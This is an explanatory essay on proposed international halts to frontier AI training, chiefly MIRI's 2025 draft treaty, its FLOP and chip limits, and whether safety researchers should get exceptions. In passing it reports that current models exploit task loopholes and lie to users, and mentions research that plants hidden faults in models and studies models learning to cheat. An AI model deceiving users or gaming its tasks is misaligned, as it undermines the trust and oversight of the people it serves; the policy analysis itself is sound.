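# International Control of a Halt to Frontier AI, and Exceptions for Safety Research

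## What a halt would restrict, and why researchers would ask for exceptions

An international halt to frontier AI would be a binding agreement between states to stop training AI systems above a set size until agreed conditions are met. "Frontier" refers to the most capable systems at a given time. No such agreement exists as of December 2026. Several groups have proposed one, but they disagree about whether anyone should be allowed to exceed the limits during the halt. The most likely applicants for exceptions are safety researchers, who try to make AI systems do what people intend or to detect when they don't, and who may want large amounts of computing power for this work. Some proposals would let an international body grant them exceptions, while a strict prohibition would allow none.

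How much that choice matters depends on what a halt would forbid. In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit research group in California, published an unusually specific answer. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains an example agreement for a coalition led by the United States and China, and gives a number for each of its main limits. Readers can use this MIRI draft to work out which experiments a halt would stop and which it would allow.

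### Training a model and running one

An AI model such as the one behind ChatGPT consists mostly of parameters, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. The largest models have hundreds of billions or trillions of them. Computers set these numbers during training by feeding the model examples, measuring the error in its output, adjusting the parameters slightly to reduce that error, and repeating the process an enormous number of times. Developers start with pre-training, in which the model learns general patterns from a very large body of data, typically by predicting the next piece of a text. Then, in post-training, they train the same model further, for instance by rewarding successful attempts at a task, so that it follows instructions or gets better at solving problems.

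Running a model, which engineers call inference, does not change its parameters. When someone types a question into a chatbot, the computer calculates a reply using the parameters already set in training.

Both activities use compute, or computing power. The basic unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation such as a multiplication, and the size of a training run is the total number of FLOP it used. These totals are so large that they are written as powers of ten. For example, 10^24 is a 1 followed by 24 zeros, and 10^25 is ten times as much. The speed of a chip is measured in FLOP per second, and is often compared with the speed of the H100, an AI chip made by Nvidia. An "H100-equivalent" is any set of chips that together work as fast as one H100.

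### Why some people want a halt, and why it would work through chips

Scher and colleagues argue for a halt because they think AI companies are not on course to be able to control superintelligence, meaning AI much more able than people at nearly all mental tasks, before they build it. Developers do not write a model's parameters or set its goals directly; they can only train it and see how it behaves. Scher and colleagues cite current models that exploit loopholes in their tasks and lie to users despite their developers' best efforts to prevent this. They think a superintelligence with the wrong goals could permanently disempower or kill humanity. They note that many experts put the chance of human extinction from future AI at around 10 per cent, and they consider that risk unacceptable. They also expect a halt to draw support from people with other worries, such as mass unemployment or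 the use of AI in weapons and surveillance. They think a country that halted alone would gain little, and estimated in 2025 that if the United States halted without China, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

States that agreed to stop would need a way to check one another's compliance. Chips are easier to monitor than software, because anyone can copy a published model in an afternoon, while frontier training takes thousands of specialised, expensive chips that few companies can make. Nvidia designs most AI chips. Taiwan's TSMC fabricates around 90 per cent of the most advanced processors that go into them, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines TSMC relies on for its finest work. An Epoch AI researcher interviewed for Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* estimated that a run of 10^27 FLOP would tie up at least 200,000 chips. A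 large site also draws a great deal of electricity.

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they can check what the chips are used for. With 2025 methods, chips training a model together must exchange far more data than chips running one, so connecting them with slow cables would make large-scale training impractical but still allow models to be run. This approach works less well for smaller sites, which are harder to find. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find a data centre of 10,000 H100-equivalents, are unsure about 1,000, and expect real difficulty below 100.

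### The limits in numbers

MIRI's example international agreement limits the number of operations (FLOP) used to train a model, though ideally its drafters would have limited the model's capabilities. *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains that nobody can know a model's capabilities until after training, when it may be too late to contain it. A developer can estimate the FLOP of a training run before it starts, and outsiders can check the figure by monitoring the chips. FLOP is a rough substitute for capability, because better data or training methods yield a more capable model from the same number of operations.

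The MIRI draft sets three limits on training and one on hardware. Anyone may carry out a training run of up to 10^22 FLOP without approval. Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer needs advance approval and must work under supervision. Nobody may carry out a training run above 10^24 FLOP. People may keep using models that exist when the agreement takes effect, whatever their size, but may not post-train them with more than 10^23 FLOP. Owners must keep any chip cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s in a declared and monitored site. Three standard servers of eight H100s each, in one building, would exceed the hardware limit.

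The figure of 16 fits the other limits, as a short calculation shows. An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations a second on numbers stored in 16 bits, and about twice as many, 1.98 x 10^15, on less precise numbers stored in 8 bits. In practice chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so the drafters assume that half of this speed goes into useful work:

16 x 1.98 x 10^15 x 0.5 ≈ 1.6 x 10^16 FLOP per second

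At that rate, the owner of a small, unmonitored cluster could reach the approval threshold of 10^22 FLOP in about 7.3 days. Reaching the training limit of 10^24 FLOP would take two years of running the machines without a break. Using the 8-bit format does not lower the count, because the draft's rule counts every operation in full. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI's *Summary* compares them to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory.

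The one-week and two-year figures come from Scher and colleagues. By the same calculation, a cluster at the hardware limit would reach the post-training ceiling of 10^23 FLOP in only 73 days, so the hardware rule does much more to enforce the training limit than the limit on modifying older models. MIRI concedes that inspectors probably could not reliably detect clusters as small as 16 H100s, so some clusters may evade the hardware rule.

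All these numbers are well below current practice. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model whose parameters were already public in 2025, took about 3 x 10^24 FLOP to train, three times the training limit. The drafters count between 50 and 100 models that had passed 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. A 10^24 FLOP training run cost around a million dollars, so the ban would begin at a scale that many small companies and some universities could afford.

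The largest runs have since grown much bigger. Our World in Data, which publishes figures collected by the research organisation Epoch AI, reported in December 2026 that the highest estimate was about 9.4 x 10^26 FLOP, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released that September. That is 940 times the training limit, and the 16 H100s of the example would need nearly 1,900 years to match it. Developers often do not disclose these totals, in which case Epoch AI estimates them from the size of the model and its data, or from the hardware. Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* gives the example of a company that discloses having used 30,000 H100s for 45 days. At the speed assumed above, that comes to about 1.2 x 10^26 FLOP. The least certain estimates in the collection could be off by a factor of 31 in either direction. Even if the figure for GPT-6 Astra were 31 times too high, the run would still have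 used 30 times the limit. The true record may also be higher, since about half of the notable models, including many of the newest leading ones, have no estimate.

The drafters set the limit low because nobody knows how many FLOP it would take to train a superintelligence. Training methods also keep improving, so they expect a run of 10^24 FLOP to produce a more capable model by the time any agreement takes effect than it did in 2025. MIRI calls its own limit a gamble that 10^24 FLOP will not be enough to train a superintelligence. Researchers who wanted to train a model from scratch on the scale of DeepSeek-V3, which is now modest, would need an exception because the agreement forbids it.

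### Which research would need an exception

Much of what safety researchers do would not run into the training limits.

| Work | Under the MIRI draft | Exception to the training limits |
|---|---|---|
| Running an existing model of any size | Allowed, in a monitored site if the cluster exceeds 16 H100-equivalents | Not needed |
| Any training up to 10^22 FLOP | Allowed without approval | Not needed |
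| Post-training an older model with 10^22 to 10^23 FLOP | Allowed with approval | Not needed |
| Training a new model with 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Allowed with approval | Not needed |
| Post-training an older model with more than 10^23 FLOP | Forbidden | Needed |
| Training a new model with more than 10^24 FLOP | Forbidden | Needed |

Researchers can do many kinds of safety research by running existing models. They can test whether a model deceives its users, try to trick it into giving dangerous help, record its internal activity while it answers, or build a second system to monitor it. None of this changes the model's parameters, and the draft does not cap the FLOP used. A team running a very large experiment would need chips at a monitored site, which might be hard to get, but it would not need an exception.

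This part of the scheme is also the most likely to be out of date. Scher and colleagues left running models largely unrestricted because, as of August 2025, existing systems did not obviously seem able to advance the creation of superintelligence through their own work. They add that once a model can automate much of AI research, governments would have to control running models as well as training them. Developers have trained considerably larger models since then. States signing a halt today might well want to restrict how people use the strongest models, and some safety research that the draft allows would then need permission too.

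Modest post-training is the next step up. For example, researchers may deliberately train a hidden fault into a model to see whether standard safety methods find or remove it. Small versions of this experiment stay under 10^22 FLOP and need no approval. For larger ones, the team would have to report all of its training code and data and an estimate of the FLOP. On-site inspectors representing the United States and China would each have to agree in writing before the run began. Splitting a project into many small runs might not avoid these requirements, since the draft's definition of a training run includes large-scale searches that repeatedly train a model with different settings.

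The halt would make it illegal to post-train an older model with more than 10^23 FLOP. The drafters saw no way to stop people from using models whose parameters are already public, but thought that states could prevent anyone from greatly improving them. Post-training can improve a model a lot. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), OpenAI probably used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 because it concentrated on post-training a smaller model. This gives safety researchers a reason to want large post-training runs of their own. If rewarding a model for finished tasks also teaches it to cheat, the effect may depend on how long training lasts, and a study at the scale companies use would probably exceed the limit. For a model as large as GPT-6 Astra, 10^23 FLOP is about a ten-thousandth of the compute used in the original training.

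Researchers might also ask for exceptions for new training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Some questions are about what a model learns during training, and researchers cannot answer them by altering a finished model. For example, they would have to train a large model without data on biological weapons to find out whether it stays ignorant of the subject. Other questions are about scale, because a safety method that works on small models may fail on larger ones. A team with either kind of question could use a smaller model and hope that the result carries over, or it could ask for an exception. The MIRI draft lets the international body grant exceptions, unlike a strict prohibition.

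The draft restricts research as well as compute, because better methods would let people build stronger models within the same FLOP limits. The restrictions cover research into more powerful or more efficient ways of training general-purpose AI, into training spread over many unmonitored locations, and into better AI chips. Officials of the international body would classify such work as either "controlled" research, which may continue under monitoring, or "banned" research, which nobody may carry out, fund, teach or publish. Research on narrow applications such as medical diagnosis would remain unrestricted.

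Safety researchers could run into these rules at any scale. Someone might invent a training method that makes models more honest and find that it also makes them more capable. Even a method without that side effect would be restricted above 10^22 FLOP, where developers may use only techniques on an approved list. MIRI says the list would include methods that existed before the agreement, and inspectors would treat later inventions as signs of illegal research. Researchers would have to get a new safety technique added to the list before testing it in a run of that size, even if the run was far below the training limit. A theorist working on more efficient training with pencil and paper could fall under the research ban without using any compute.

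## The case for a prohibition with no research exceptions

Under a strict prohibition, neither companies nor safety researchers could exceed the training limit. Supporters accept that this would stop some useful experiments, but they think exceptions would do more harm, because a permitted run could still produce a dangerous system and officials with the power to grant permits would find it hard to keep refusing them.

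The best-known demand for such a rule came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI. In March 2023, an open letter called on AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Yudkowsky didn't sign because he thought the letter asked for too little. In an essay for TIME, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down* (2023), he called for an indefinite, worldwide ban on new large training runs, with "no exceptions, including for governments or militaries." He also wanted to shut down the large chip clusters and lower the limit on training compute as training methods became more efficient.

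In one copy of the essay, a later sentence rules out exceptions "for governments and militaries", while the excerpts on the Effective Altruism Forum read "No exceptions for anyone, including governments and militaries". Neither passage mentions safety researchers, but Yudkowsky's wording of the ban covers them.

Yudkowsky considered one exception, for AI trained solely to solve problems in biology and biotechnology. Developers could not train it on text from the internet, and would have to stop training before it began to talk or plan. He added that he would drop the idea if it even remotely complicated the issue, which it probably would. Inspectors could check what data went into such a model, but whether it had begun to plan would depend on what it had learned, and he argued in the same essay that nobody can calculate in advance when important abilities will appear.

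### Checking a rule without permits

If all large training runs are banned, inspectors who find one know at once that it is a violation. With exceptions, they would have to check whether the team had a permit and was using the code, data and amount of compute that the permit named. Foreign intelligence services could estimate a site's size and power use from outside, but would have to trust the international body about the rest.

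Permitted runs also need the fast connections between chips that a halt could otherwise remove. At the H100 speed assumed above, a safety team with permission for a run of 10^25 FLOP would need about 1,300 connected chips to finish in 90 days. The same chips could complete a secret run of 10^24 FLOP, the MIRI draft's training limit, in nine days.

How much a strict prohibition would simplify inspection depends on what else the agreement allows. Under the MIRI draft, inspectors would already supervise runs of up to 10^24 FLOP. By the same arithmetic, a run at that limit would occupy about 130 fast-connected chips for 90 days, and its operators could exceed the limit by letting it continue. Inspectors would therefore have to read code and count FLOP even if the body never granted an exception, and a handful of declared larger runs would add little to their work. A strict prohibition would simplify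 inspection much more under Yudkowsky's 2023 proposal, which would leave no large clusters to inspect.

### The danger of a permitted run

A model's abilities do not depend on why somebody trained it, so if a training run would produce a system that people could not control, it would do so whether a safety team or a company ran it. Yudkowsky thought a laboratory could cross a critical line without noticing, and that nobody would survive the first serious mistake with superintelligence to learn from it. A review panel could study the plans beforehand, but MIRI concedes that nobody can know a model's capabilities until after training.

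Unpredictability is a better argument for limiting exceptions than for refusing them all. It is a strong reason to refuse runs that are larger than any before or that use new methods, but a weaker reason to refuse a repetition of earlier work. Companies have already trained models with hundreds of times the compute that the MIRI draft allows. A team that wanted to train a model of 10^25 FLOP by a familiar method, leaving out data on biological weapons, could predict the result fairly well.

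### The pressure to say yes

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, discuss a related proposal in *Why not use international cooperation to build AI safely*, part of an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The proposal would ban advanced AI research everywhere except in one international institute. Yudkowsky and Soares worry that the institute's leaders would see approving research as part of their job. Those leaders might have to refuse thousands of research proposals over several decades, while enthusiastic scientists promised a cure for cancer and guaranteed that the next machine would be safe.

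Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with two disasters of 1986. Operators at Chernobyl had attempted their safety test in 1982, 1984 and 1985 before the attempt that destroyed the reactor, and NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger after three delays in quick succession. They think another delay would have been embarrassing in both cases. They admit that they know less about institutions than about AI. Two famous accidents are also poor evidence of how often officials give in to such pressure, because few people remember the launches that managers sensibly postponed. In addition, the institute they imagine exists to build AI. A body created to prevent large training runs might attract more cautious staff, though the same people would apply to it for exceptions.

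Governments would seek exceptions for their own laboratories. Yudkowsky wrote in 2023 that if the United States acted first, China would need to see that the United States was not seeking an advantage. An exception for an American laboratory would make that harder to believe, and China could reasonably ask for one of equal size. Companies would also compare their treatment with that of their competitors. The Decoder's *If anyone builds it, everyone dies, researchers warn* reports that Yudkowsky called OpenAI's management noticeably worse than the rest and some of Anthropic's employees noticeably better, but said the law should treat all the companies the same way.

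Officials might also fail to keep up. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published Plan A, a proposal for the United States and China to slow AI development while frontier research continues in the open. A reader commenting on the announcement imagined how the plan's controls on research methods would work. In this scenario, an American regulator has 200 staff, 50 of whom joined because they were worried about an ocean data centre harming fish. An Indian company publishes a vague paper on a new training dataset, and academics suspect that its model has become smarter. The regulator is busy with complaints about bias and persuasion, and by the time its talks with the Indian authorities make progress, European and American companies have probably copied the method.

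In a similar scene in *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a dispute over letting models keep learning after their release reaches the American president and Xi Jinping. They threaten and yell at each other before Xi agrees to a ban if the United States adopts one too. Both stories are invented, and both concern research methods, which are harder to define than a number of FLOP. But a request for compute would raise the same kind of dispute once officials had to judge what a run was for.

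### Research that needs little compute

A strict prohibition would hinder safety research less if researchers had little use for large training runs. Yudkowsky and Soares think nobody yet has the technical ability to benefit from a joint research project. They compare such a project to a meeting of alchemists, who could agree on the best plan available and still not turn lead into gold.

Another commenter on Plan A makes a similar argument about compute. They want a blanket ban on creating and deploying new models, and see a 98 per cent chance of extinction or loss of human control if the major companies continue much as they have. They would let MIRI and independent researchers such as John Wentworth and Steven Byrnes continue their work, at least until governments could stop all AI research. The commenter writes that compute is "basically useless" for that kind of work and will probably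 remain so for a few more decades. They would also let people keep using models that companies have already deployed widely, so experiments on those models could continue.

That judgement is contested and concerns only one school of research. Researchers who examine what large models learn during training would have nothing to study.

Yudkowsky and Soares want humanity to build smarter-than-human AI eventually, but recommend first investing in ways to make adults more intelligent. This could take a very long time. In the Plan A discussion, someone who had co-written a proposal to raise adult intelligence by gene editing called that proposal "very overly optimistic" and said it would need big breakthroughs. The same person thought editing the genes of future children was quite likely to work within a couple of decades, but those children would then need time to grow up.

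### How absolute the published proposals are

A ban can be temporary and still allow no exceptions. Deciding when to lift it for everyone is separate from deciding who may exceed its limits before then. Scott Alexander, in *Book Review* (2025), described Yudkowsky and Soares as wanting to ban all capability research at once and restart it only in some distant future.

In 2023 Andrea Miotti, then at the AI company Conjecture, published a draft treaty in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*. It would require states to prohibit civilian and military systems above 10^24 FLOP, the threshold MIRI also chose two years later. Miotti's draft is stricter than MIRI's in that it also covers possessing and using such systems, not only developing them. Under it, a safety researcher could not legally run DeepSeek-V3 or train a successor.

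The treaty contains no exception for any state or company, but it commits states to negotiate the creation of an international agency that would do research on "highly powerful" AI systems. The cap could be lifted once the agency had compelling evidence that it could safely build and deploy human-level AI and superintelligence. Miotti does not say whether the agency could exceed the cap to get that evidence. The ban binds states, and the agency would not be a state, but its computers would have to be on some state's territory.

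The *Statement on Superintelligence* leaves the matter open too. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, released it on 22 October 2025, and its supporters included the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon (Bloomberg, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). It had 71,390 signatures by July 2026. Its single sentence calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it will be done "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it. It sets no training limit and does not specify who would decide when scientists agree.

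In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence* (2025), Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI and supports the *Statement*, interprets it as a ban on actions with a substantial chance of directly creating superintelligence. On that reading, a safety team could train a model well above 10^24 FLOP without an exception. One signatory objected in a comment that the ban should start at human-level AI, because adding hardware to such a system would make it superintelligent.

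Yudkowsky now recommends a less absolute prohibition than he did in his 2023 essay. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026), he calls for a line drawn "sharply and conservatively", with AI chips gathered in a limited number of data centres and used only under international supervision. He refers readers to MIRI's draft treaty, which lets an international body grant exceptions. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of his and Soares's book, also allows such exceptions, although it would make operators power off any AI chips whose use inspectors could not verify.

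Only Yudkowsky's 2023 essay, if one ignores the biology idea, and the Plan A commenter's call for no new models at all are therefore absolute, and neither is a worked-out treaty.

### States with no lawful route

If researchers conclude that they need a large training run to learn how to make AI safe, and the agreement gives them no way to request one, a government that takes the danger seriously has a respectable reason to run the experiment in secret, without inspectors, or to leave the agreement. Miotti's treaty would let a state withdraw on only six months' notice if it decided that extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests.

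In an exchange that Mowshowitz quotes, the policy analyst Dean Ball objected to a ban on superintelligence "until proven safe" because he could not see how existing research could proceed under it. He would have kept quiet about a call never to build superintelligence. If a halt ends only when scientists agree on safety, but forbids the experiments they need to reach agreement, it will never meet its own condition for ending. A commenter in *What's the plan for Plan A legislation* doubts that a deal against all AI progress could last for millennia, and expects the world to face the same choices again once it dissolves.

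Supporters of a strict prohibition can answer that research is not the main reason states would cheat. As another commenter on Plan A pointed out, the United States and China could each gain power by building stronger AI than the agreement allowed, and lowering the limit would not remove that incentive. Research exceptions would not remove it either, and a state looking for an advantage might even use an approved safety project as cover.

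Yudkowsky supports using force against violators if diplomacy fails. In 2026 he gave the example of a North Korean data centre full of stolen chips, which he thinks other countries should be prepared to destroy with conventional weapons. He has cited Israel's 1981 airstrike on the unfinished Osirak reactor in Iraq as a precedent. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum noted that this was a nuclear power attacking a country without nuclear weapons. Such a threat would be much less believable between the United States and China, whose compliance matters most.

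Some of Plan A's readers would rather remove the means of cheating. One proposed destroying many of the existing AI chips, along with the factories and machines that make new ones, and estimated that rebuilding the industry would take 10 to 20 years if the agreement collapsed. One of Plan A's authors replied that a hidden project with 100,000 chips might then gain a large advantage, because everyone else would have stopped. The reader put the chance that spies would find such a project above 70 per cent, and thought most of its chips would fail after about five years, with no replacements available. If the reader is right, a strict prohibition could survive a good deal of cheating, but governments would first have to agree to destroy chips and factories, which is far more drastic than refusing research exceptions.

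States could also change the rule. Miotti's treaty provides for a review of the cap at least once a year, so a government with a good case for a larger run could ask the others to raise it. This would be lawful but clumsy, because raising the limit from 10^24 to 10^25 FLOP for one safety team would allow runs of that size for every company in every member state. Negotiators who refused all exceptions in order to keep the halt strict might therefore end up relaxing it for everyone.

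## The case for a prohibition with exceptions granted by an international body

An exception lets one team exceed the training limit while the limit stays in place for everyone else. People who favour exceptions may want as long and broad a halt as supporters of a strict prohibition do, but the two groups disagree about who should decide the hard cases, and when. Under a strict prohibition, the negotiators decide them all when they sign the agreement. An agreement with exceptions also forbids large training runs by default, but lets a standing body permit a particular run years later, when it knows more than the negotiators did.

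### Why leave room for judgement

Negotiators would know little about how much training compute makes a model dangerous, and what they knew would go out of date. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to train a model of a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued for four years after signing, a run of 10^24 FLOP would produce a model that would have taken about 8 x 10^25 FLOP at signing, since 3^4 is 81. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, alone cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven. The halt's research ban should slow this progress, but some would probably continue. The MIRI draft therefore lets officials test models trained under supervision and lower the limits if those models are more capable than expected. Officials could also use these tests to recognise when a run is less dangerous than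 its size suggests.

A halt is also meant to be temporary. MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) describes the aim as buying time to study and solve the problems of superintelligence, so that the halt can be lifted. Scher and colleagues suggest that before it is lifted, alignment researchers, who study how to give AI the goals its makers intend, might need a record of solving problems over several years and agreement on which methods work. States might also want strong controls on misuse and an internationally monitored project to build advanced AI cautiously.

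Researchers may be able to build that record by studying existing models, in which case exceptions will hardly matter. If they can't, a strict prohibition might never end. Negotiators who allow exceptions don't have to know in advance which is true, but exceptions also put officials under the pressure that Yudkowsky and Soares worry about.

Safety teams would also need permission beforehand for a legal reason. Under the MIRI draft, states must assume that anyone who breaks the training limits without authorisation is trying to create superintelligence. They could respond with sanctions and, as a last resort, with sabotage or a military strike on the data centre. A safety team could not defend itself afterwards by proving its good intentions, so inspectors would not have to judge motives after finding a large run.

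Scher and colleagues point to a similar default in American law. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made all information about building nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, produced it. The Atomic Energy Commission could then release whatever it judged harmless.

### The Council and the technical body

The MIRI draft divides power between an Executive Council of governments and a Coalition Technical Body staffed by specialists. The Council's initial members are the United States and China, and MIRI says they may "perhaps ultimately" be the only ones. The members appoint the head of the technical body, set and fund its budget, and approve short-notice inspections. The Council acts by consensus, so either member can block a proposal. Either can also veto any decision of the technical body.

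Other states have much less influence. The Council may invite some of them to its discussions, and all of them can recommend amendments and attend a review conference every three years. The Council does not have to adopt their suggestions.

A Director-General runs the technical body for a four-year term, which the Council can renew once or cut short. The body's divisions track chips, check how owners use them, test new models and supervise research. In an emergency, the Director-General can immediately change the training limits, the size of cluster that needs monitoring, or the boundaries of restricted research. The change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it.

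If somebody published a method that could produce a dangerous model with only 10^23 FLOP, the Director-General could lower the training limit the same day. But if either the United States or China objected, the old limit would return a month later. This power would seldom help a safety team that wanted an exception quickly, because the Director-General may use it only when waiting would pose a security risk.

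### The exception clause

The draft covers exceptions in two sentences of Article IV(4). The technical body can authorise them for activities such as safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology, and for others "deemed safe by the Director-General". Either Council member can veto the decision. An exception may permit a run above the training limit with the technical body's oversight. For a smaller run that would ordinarily need approval, it may create a presumption that the body will approve it.

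Safety research fits this wording awkwardly. An evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do, and most evaluations involve no training. A team that wanted to train a large model to study how deception develops would not be running an evaluation, and might have to rely on the catch-all category of activities that the Director-General considers safe. MIRI's summary of the draft is a little more helpful, since it describes exceptions for specialised training runs with "narrow safety or medical purposes". But a model that reads X-rays fits that description much more easily than the general-purpose models that safety researchers often need to study because those are the ones they worry about.

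The clause is also unclear about post-training. Article IV(4) mentions the main training limit but not the separate, lower limit for post-training. Officials would probably read the clause as covering both, since it would be odd if the technical body could permit a new model of any size but not a large modification of an old one. The drafters could clarify this with a few words.

The wording allows an exception to cover either a whole class of activity or a single project. A general exception for driving software might be reasonable, because inspectors can tell what the software is for. A general exception for safety research would encourage AI companies to describe their next models as safety projects. Permission for one named run, with its code, data and amount of compute fixed in advance, would be easier to police.

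Even with an exception, the team would still need the agreement of the American and Chinese inspectors at the site, because the draft does not waive that requirement for excepted runs. Each government could therefore block the project at two points, first in the Council and then at the data centre. The technical body could also pause the run later if monitoring revealed worrying abilities.

### Permitted techniques and restricted research

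The technical body maintains the AI Technique Whitelist, the draft's list of approved methods for runs above 10^22 FLOP. It can add a method, subject to the same veto. The list simplifies inspection because inspectors can compare a team's code with approved techniques instead of working out what an unfamiliar one might do. It is a bigger obstacle for safety researchers than for most other users, since they often want to test new training methods.

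Article VIII sets separate rules for research itself. The technical body's Research Controls division, to which every member state sends a representative, classifies restricted work as either "Controlled", which may continue under the division's review, or "Banned". The draft contains no criterion for choosing between the two.

Researchers can ask the division where a boundary lies or ask it to move one. A safety team might argue that a type of training should be Controlled because it mainly makes models easier to supervise. Individual scientists can therefore approach the international body without going through their governments. The field is small enough for officials to get to know many applicants. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers.

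The right to request a change is limited because the division has no deadline for answering and either Council member can veto the change. A successful request would also move the boundary for everyone, including companies that wanted to use the same method to build stronger models.

How many safety projects the agreement would restrict depends on its exact wording. The earlier version, on the website of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, restricted any improvement in frontier training methods that made models more capable or more efficient, and all research into kinds of AI other than machine learning. The narrower November 2025 draft restricts training methods that would "significantly" increase capabilities towards superintelligence or "dramatically" reduce the compute required. A method that made a model more honest and very slightly better at mathematics fell under the earlier wording,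 but probably does not fall under the later one. However, the drafters' notes to Article VIII still describe restricted research as anything that advances AI capabilities or performance, so officials who followed the notes would restrict much more than the article requires.

Some researchers will discover a restricted method by accident. The draft requires every state to set up a secure channel for reporting and containing such discoveries. The division's classification of the work would then determine whether the discoverer could continue it.

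### Whether an exception also lifts the research ban

Under the draft's wording, permission to exceed the training limit does not include permission to do banned research. The exception clause is in the article on training and applies only to the size of training runs. The ban on research is in a separate article, which contains no exceptions.

If a team wanted to spend 10^25 FLOP testing a new training method that made training much cheaper, and that it hoped would stop models from deceiving their users, it would need an exception for the size of the run. The technical body would also have to add the method to the list of permitted techniques, and the Research Controls division would have to decide that the method was not Banned. With only the exception, the team could train a large model by an old method, but it might learn nothing about the new one.

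There is a good reason to decide separately on training runs and on research into new training methods. Inspectors can confine a training run to one building, monitor it and stop it, but they cannot contain a cheaper training method once enough people know it. An international body might therefore sensibly allow a very large run that uses familiar techniques while refusing a small experiment with a dangerous new technique.

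If a team needs both, the draft's solution is to reclassify the research as Controlled, which changes the rule for everyone. It would be safer to let the division license one project to use a banned method at a named site and keep the results secret, but the draft does not provide for this. Because the ban also covers publishing, a team with an exception could break the agreement by describing its method in a journal.

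### What the draft leaves open

The technical body "may" authorise an exception, but the draft lists no conditions under which it must grant or refuse one. "Deemed safe" could mean that the model cannot cause a catastrophe, that the chance of one is acceptably small, or that inspectors could stop the run in time. An applicant also does not have to show that the research is important, or that a smaller run would not answer the question.

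Nobody outside the technical body has to review the request. The Director-General could consult independent researchers but would not have to, and could appoint like-minded people. The Council's members have no deadline for using their veto, so a team could get its exception, rent chips, begin training and then lose its permission halfway through.

Under the earlier draft, a developer could consider a proposed run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP approved if the international body did not respond within thirty days. The body could extend this period as often as it liked, but states could appeal against excessive delay. These rules did not apply to exceptions above the training limit. The later draft drops them and requires developers to wait for written approval.

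A team whose request was refused could not appeal the decision itself, because only states can use the draft's dispute procedure. Its government could raise the matter with the Council, but if a Council member's veto had caused the refusal, that member would help decide the dispute.

The team would also have to find chips. The draft lets data-centre owners keep their hardware, subject to monitoring, and does not require the technical body to provide any for research. The Council can limit how many AI chips factories make each year, which might leave few to spare. In a 2025 post about countries outside the agreement, MIRI suggests offering members access to the coalition's clusters for socially beneficial uses, and paying former AI developers to move into safer research. Neither would guarantee compute to a team with an exception. The earlier text let states make voluntary contributions for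 alignment research, but the later draft omits this.

Treaties often leave such details for later. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty left the specifics of inspections to agreements between each country and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and the MIRI draft marks several places where negotiators would have to add an annex. Still, a state deciding whether to sign would want to know how easily its rival could get an exception, and it could not learn this from an unwritten annex. Scher and colleagues published their proposal in conference proceedings in July 2026, and none of the titles listed on MIRI's governance blog up to that September concerns exceptions.

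### How other proposed agencies would decide

Several other groups have designed bodies that could permit large training runs. The designs differ on who should decide and what an applicant would have to prove.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews recent proposals and recommends a Conditional AI Safety Treaty. Under the treaty, a network of AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced models, would set a compute threshold. Developers could exceed it only if they convinced the institutes the risk was acceptable. PauseAI (2024), a campaign group, wants an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency to approve large training runs and the release of the resulting models. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button" that would restrict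 access to chips through licences, limits built into the hardware and trade controls. In 2025 Haydn Belfield proposed an International AI Agency that would monitor national regulators and harmonise their rules.

| Proposal | Who decides | What they can permit | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier text (If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies) | Two-thirds of a 15-member Executive Council | Runs above 10^24 FLOP for safety evaluations, medicine and other activities | The Director-General deems the activity safe |
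| MIRI draft (Scher and colleagues) | Technical body, subject to an American or Chinese veto | The same | The same |
| International AI safety agency (PauseAI) | The agency | Training and release of large models, including models stronger than GPT-4 | For models stronger than GPT-4, guaranteed safety |
| Conditional AI Safety Treaty (Scholefield and colleagues) | AI safety institutes, with states enforcing their decisions | Any model above the threshold, whatever its purpose | No unacceptable risk, judged by audits |
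| "Pause Button" (Al Ramiah and colleagues) | Regulators, with an expert panel to revise the limit | Use of large clusters by authorised operators | A compute limit, adjusted as training becomes more efficient |
| International AI Agency (Belfield) | National regulators, monitored by the agency | Large runs that meet national rules | Risk assessment and prior approval |

PauseAI's test is the hardest to pass. The agency it proposes could allow a model stronger than GPT-4 only if the model's safety "can be guaranteed", and PauseAI accepts that this may never happen. Safety teams often want to train a model to find out whether a method works, so they could not offer a guarantee beforehand. For such experiments, PauseAI's plan would be much like a strict prohibition, though it would start at 10^25 FLOP, ten times MIRI's limit.

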